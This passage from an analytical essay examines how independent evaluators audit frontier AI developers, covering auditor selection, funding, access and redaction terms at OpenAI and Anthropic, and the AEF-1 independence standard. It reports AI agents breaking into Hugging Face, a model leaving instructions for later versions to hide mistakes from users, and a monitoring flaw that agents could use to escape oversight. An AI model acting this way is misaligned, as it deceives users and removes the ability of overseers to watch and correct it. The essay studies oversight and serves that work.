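The Gujarat experiment partly answers this objection. Auditors there did not compete for work at the reformed plants, but in the second year they competed for the accuracy bonus. A regulator could go further and assign more audits to the auditors with the best records. Auditors can therefore compete on accuracy even when they are randomly assigned, as long as someone can measure accuracy. With back-checks, they could also face the consequences of poor work within months instead of a decade. This answer is weaker for frontier AI, because the back-checkers would need to be able to find what a good auditor might miss.

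Another response is to remove the legal protection that makes a lenient certificate valuable, as California did with SB 813. Developers then gain less by shopping for a lenient auditor, but because audits under that law are voluntary, they also have less reason to be audited at all.

Freedman's hope of keeping facts out of politics seems the weakest part of the case. Scholl points out that strong evidence of vaccines' safety has not protected them from political attack, and nothing in the plan, as he describes it, would protect AI tests any better. Scholl's argument about shopping for auditors is more convincing than Freedman's as long as developers choose their own, but it applies less to licensed auditors whom someone else assigns and checks.

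### Other ways to choose and pay

The main alternatives change different parts of the relationship.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government auditor | The government | Taxpayers or the industry | Too few experts; political pressure |
| Pooled funding alone | Usually the developer | A common fund | The developer can still shop |
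| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or a fund | Too few qualified auditors; side payments |
| Oversight board alone | The developer | The developer | The board may check only paperwork |

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States. Government bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, government bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government oversight.

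On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle company governance, security and tests that use only a model's answers. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Their study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure which divisions work best. Government inspection can also fail, and in Gujarat its failure was the reason private auditors were brought in.

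Pooled funding has wide support. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool stops a developer from withholding the fee, but an auditor will still want to please whoever awards the next contract. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where a central fund without random assignment would have left plants free to shop around for auditors.

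Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but they have little reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risks if their policies exclude or cap those losses.

Having a regulator assign auditors is the most direct remedy for auditor shopping. For frontier AI, a regulator might assign a team drawn from several specialist organisations for two or three years, then replace part of it at a time. This would preserve knowledge of the developer without letting the developer choose its next auditor. No one appears to have tested this arrangement. A developer could still offer an assigned auditor a side payment, a future job or unusually good access. The Gujarat reform combined assignment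 with back-checks because of this kind of risk.

An oversight board would supervise auditors but wouldn't change who chooses them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) warn of what the sociologist Michael Power called a "regress of mistrust". If the public can't see whether audits work, it stops trusting the auditors and demands audits of them, and then has to decide whether to trust the new auditors. They propose publishing the audit criteria and at least part of the results. Lam and several co-authors work for BABL AI, which sells audits.

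Gujarat's back-checkers avoided some of this problem by measuring the pollution again instead of reviewing the auditors' files. An AI oversight board could do the same by repeating some tests and adding new ones. The government institutes in Britain and the United States seem best suited to this work because they have technical staff and do not compete for audit contracts. But most outside testing still depends on the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw from a back-checker for the same reasons it can drop an auditor.

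## Access and publication terms at AI developers

METR takes no money from AI developers, but it can depend on them for access, information and approval to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed these terms in the post. OpenAI also supplied the model, its unedited reasoning and written answers to METR's questions.

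The developer also decides which records and staff an auditor sees, and often has a say in what the auditor publishes. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

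Some of these terms lower d, the chance that the auditor detects disguised unsafe output, for example by letting the developer withhold a training run from the auditor. Terms that let the developer delete a paragraph from the auditor's report don't change d, because the auditor has already found the problem, but customers and regulators may never learn of it.

### Two investigations in the summer of 2026

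After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them and received a more complete set only on the last visit, so a two-day investigation would have relied on the earlier, incomplete set.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They say that, apart from the redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But OpenAI didn't have to threaten them to affect the report. They said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this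 affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

The same two organisations tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building.

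METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose redactions independently. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

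The pilot worked well for finding problems but much less well for informing the public. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold some details, since someone could use a published exploit before the company fixed the system. That reason weakens once the fix works, and it doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say that OpenAI had removed something. The evaluators expect more transparency in future evaluations.

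### What the developers are protecting

Reuters' sources say Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that evaluators working inside the company could take its secrets to a rival. The worry is plausible, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models and METR works with both companies. Most technology companies bar contractors from sharing confidential information, and these two have more to lose than most if they go public at the valuations they hope for.

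A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that no monitor can read. An evaluator who doesn't know about the change could trust the monitor too much.

The companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. Either measure would make leaks less likely but could also make audits worse. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and evaluators who have seen only one developer have less to compare it with.

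Reuters' sources said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. The summer pilot was evidently an exception.

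### Anthropic's three levels

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The METR team has desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. None of the accounts mentions a list of approved interviewees.

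METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This is a reasonable compromise, although it leaves Anthropic to judge when evaluators need information they haven't seen.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. To limit leaks, the METR team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

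METR has the highest of three levels of access:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Is Anthropic's approval needed to publish? | Yes | No, but it can redact | No, but it can redact |
| Can the evaluator publicly dispute redactions? | No such right reported | Yes | Yes |
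| Example | SecureBio | None named | METR |

Anthropic says new evaluators start with fewer rights while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. These criteria don't include whether their findings are favourable. Still, SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report under Level 1 terms, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

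A developer's right to approve publication can also mislead readers who see only the reports it allows. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reviews find a serious problem and that the developer blocks half of those 20. The public then sees 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, are critical, although the evaluators found serious problems in 20% of their reviews. If evaluators could at least announce that they had finished a review and the company had blocked it, readers would know that ten reports were missing.

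Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly for the first phase of their work together. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

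METR's arrangement avoids that problem, though METR acknowledges that developers give it free access to their models. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the same AI safety movement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations it calls assessors. The blog thezvi quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo Research published about the terms.

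| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Selected models and records; approved interviewees |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | One training run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models; no public results about internal-only models |
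| Goodfire | Use its tools for reading models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The accounts of these agreements don't report what OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, if anything.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether hard testing leads them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

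Access to training records should help Apollo detect problems that a test of the finished model would miss. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training telling later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. A model that followed such instructions might look fine in a final test. But OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, so Apollo could still miss a record that would reveal the hidden behaviour.

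METR can set its own priorities within the training run and decide how to search it. The largest run is a sensible place to look, and selecting by size makes it harder for OpenAI to cherry-pick a well-behaved run. OpenAI acknowledges, though, that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training has suppressed evidence of something worse. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

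As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Even a perfect assessment could therefore miss a safety commitment that OpenAI had quietly stopped keeping. The short terms also leave periods when no assessor is watching. In the simulation of repeated audits, the company that cheated only between audits escaped detection because it knew the dates, and OpenAI will know when a four-month assessment ends.

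### Talking to staff

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can show outside researchers their blind spots. Employees can also report things that never reached a log or that a colleague deleted from one.

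OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo can interview. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer therefore could not report something about a manager to Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that somebody turned a monitor off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it can't see those records, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

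The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and their casual remarks aren't company statements. OpenAI may also be concerned about lawsuits. According to ITPro, California sued the company shortly before it announced the agreements, over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

The confirmation rule mostly limits what the public learns, since Apollo can still follow up on a tip it has heard. The list of approved interviewees is a more serious problem because it may stop Apollo from hearing the tip at all.

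To use hypothetical numbers, if five engineers know about a disguise and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor in private, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the assessor's own tests catch the disguise 20% of the time, as in the illustration, these conversations raise the overall detection rate from 20% to about 53%. The developer with the cheap disguise would prefer to fix its system at any rate above 25%.

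Now suppose the engineers become afraid to talk, and the chance that each one does falls to 1%. The overall detection rate drops to 24%, so disguising unsafe output is again in the developer's interest, even though the assessor's tests are as good as before. The calculation assumes that every tip is proof, which is generous, but even a vague tip can help an assessor with six weeks and a great many records decide where to look.

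### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, which gave its other employees a reason to be careful. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to thezvi, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the attack.

OpenAI's stated reason, as thezvi paraphrases it, was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no position on whether that was justified. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for giving an outsider, even a safety researcher, information that the agreement between them doesn't cover.

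Mikita Balesni, one of the three former employees, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the departure, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman had promised employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", Balesni wrote. After OpenAI announced the four agreements, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. All three former employees say the structure of the agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

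The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI dismissed them for breaking a legitimate rule or for being too open with evaluators. For detection, the reason may matter less than what the remaining staff believe. An engineer who isn't sure which information she can share will find it safer to share none. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if the company doesn't make clear what staff may share.

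A developer could reduce the fear by telling staff in writing what they can discuss with assessors, allowing private interviews, and promising not to retaliate against anyone who stays within those rules. The Illinois law described earlier protects safety staff who report violations to the state, but a conversation with a private assessor may not count as such a report.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile and the assessors credible, but concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since outside researchers will see training records that few outsiders have seen, but OpenAI chooses both the records and the researchers in advance.

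### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators had already set out what they wanted in the open letter mentioned earlier, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026. The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions, which the table compares with the two companies' terms.

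| What the signatories ask for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on findings | No payment, but free use of models | Varies; Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several evaluators, who can disclose disagreements | Only METR has employee-like access so far | Four, each with its own subject |
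| Transparency, with narrow and temporary redactions | Narrow categories; no time limit reported | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None reported | None reported |
| Access like that of senior staff who do similar work, including private conversations | Mostly, but not to model architecture | Selected records and approved interviewees |

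Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to these conditions but doesn't fully meet them. The signatories accept limits on access that protect customers and other outsiders, which covers Anthropic's customer data, but they make no such exception for model architecture. They would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, so METR could use the architecture to look for problems, and Anthropic could then remove the details from the published report.

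The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without the company filtering what they say. This could matter a great deal when a finding is too sensitive to publish, because the board can stop a release even if the public never learns why.

METR proposed similar terms in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to examine whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Its agreement with OpenAI covers much of this, but only for the models and data that OpenAI selects.

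The case for publishing evidence as well as conclusions is stronger in AI auditing than in most fields. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so "verifying" a company's safety claims is premature. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because readers know roughly what the auditor checked. If experts disagree about what counts as evidence, readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator's judgement on the point in dispute.

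### How independent is independent enough?

The forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. It requires, among other things, that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised both the standard and the network of organisations behind it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links between the forum's twelve members and the AI industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the organisations that judged oil companies. He also quotes a good test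 from METR's own policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict of interest.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that its checklist would miss some serious conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about conflicts over several years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous four.

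His examples include a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks anyway, though the checklist question didn't require it, and those disclosures are his source. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might also have covered the talks. The loophole is therefore smaller than he suggests, but a standard that relies on evaluators to volunteer their most awkward facts will work best for those who would disclose them without it.

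If an evaluator has a pending job offer from the developer, disclosing it may not be enough. Readers can then discount the report, but they can't recover findings that the evaluator might otherwise have pursued harder. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would be safer. Apollo Research's rules bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, although it isn't clear whether a job offer counts.

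Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire rejected the idea. Goodfire therefore has financial reasons to please OpenAI and an investor that might gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, and it's hard to say in which direction these incentives would bias its findings.

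Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's funders hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to find the evaluators believable. But indirect funding doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which is evidence that evaluators from this network do report unwelcome facts. Donors could easily disclose their stakes, which would let readers judge for themselves.

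His hardest objection to answer is that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation. METR and Redwood's account of the Hugging Face report supports him, since they admit that concern about future invitations influenced their drafting. Disclosure helps readers interpret a report but doesn't remove the reason for caution.

A contract could reduce the risk that an evaluator loses access for publishing a harsh report, if the developer agreed to several years of access and could end the agreement only for a stated cause, such as a leak. The open letter's condition on retaliation has a similar aim, but its signatories mention lawsuits and lost funding and don't specifically mention losing access. A developer that grants access voluntarily can still decline to renew the agreement, and it doesn't have to give a reason unless a law requires it to admit an evaluator.
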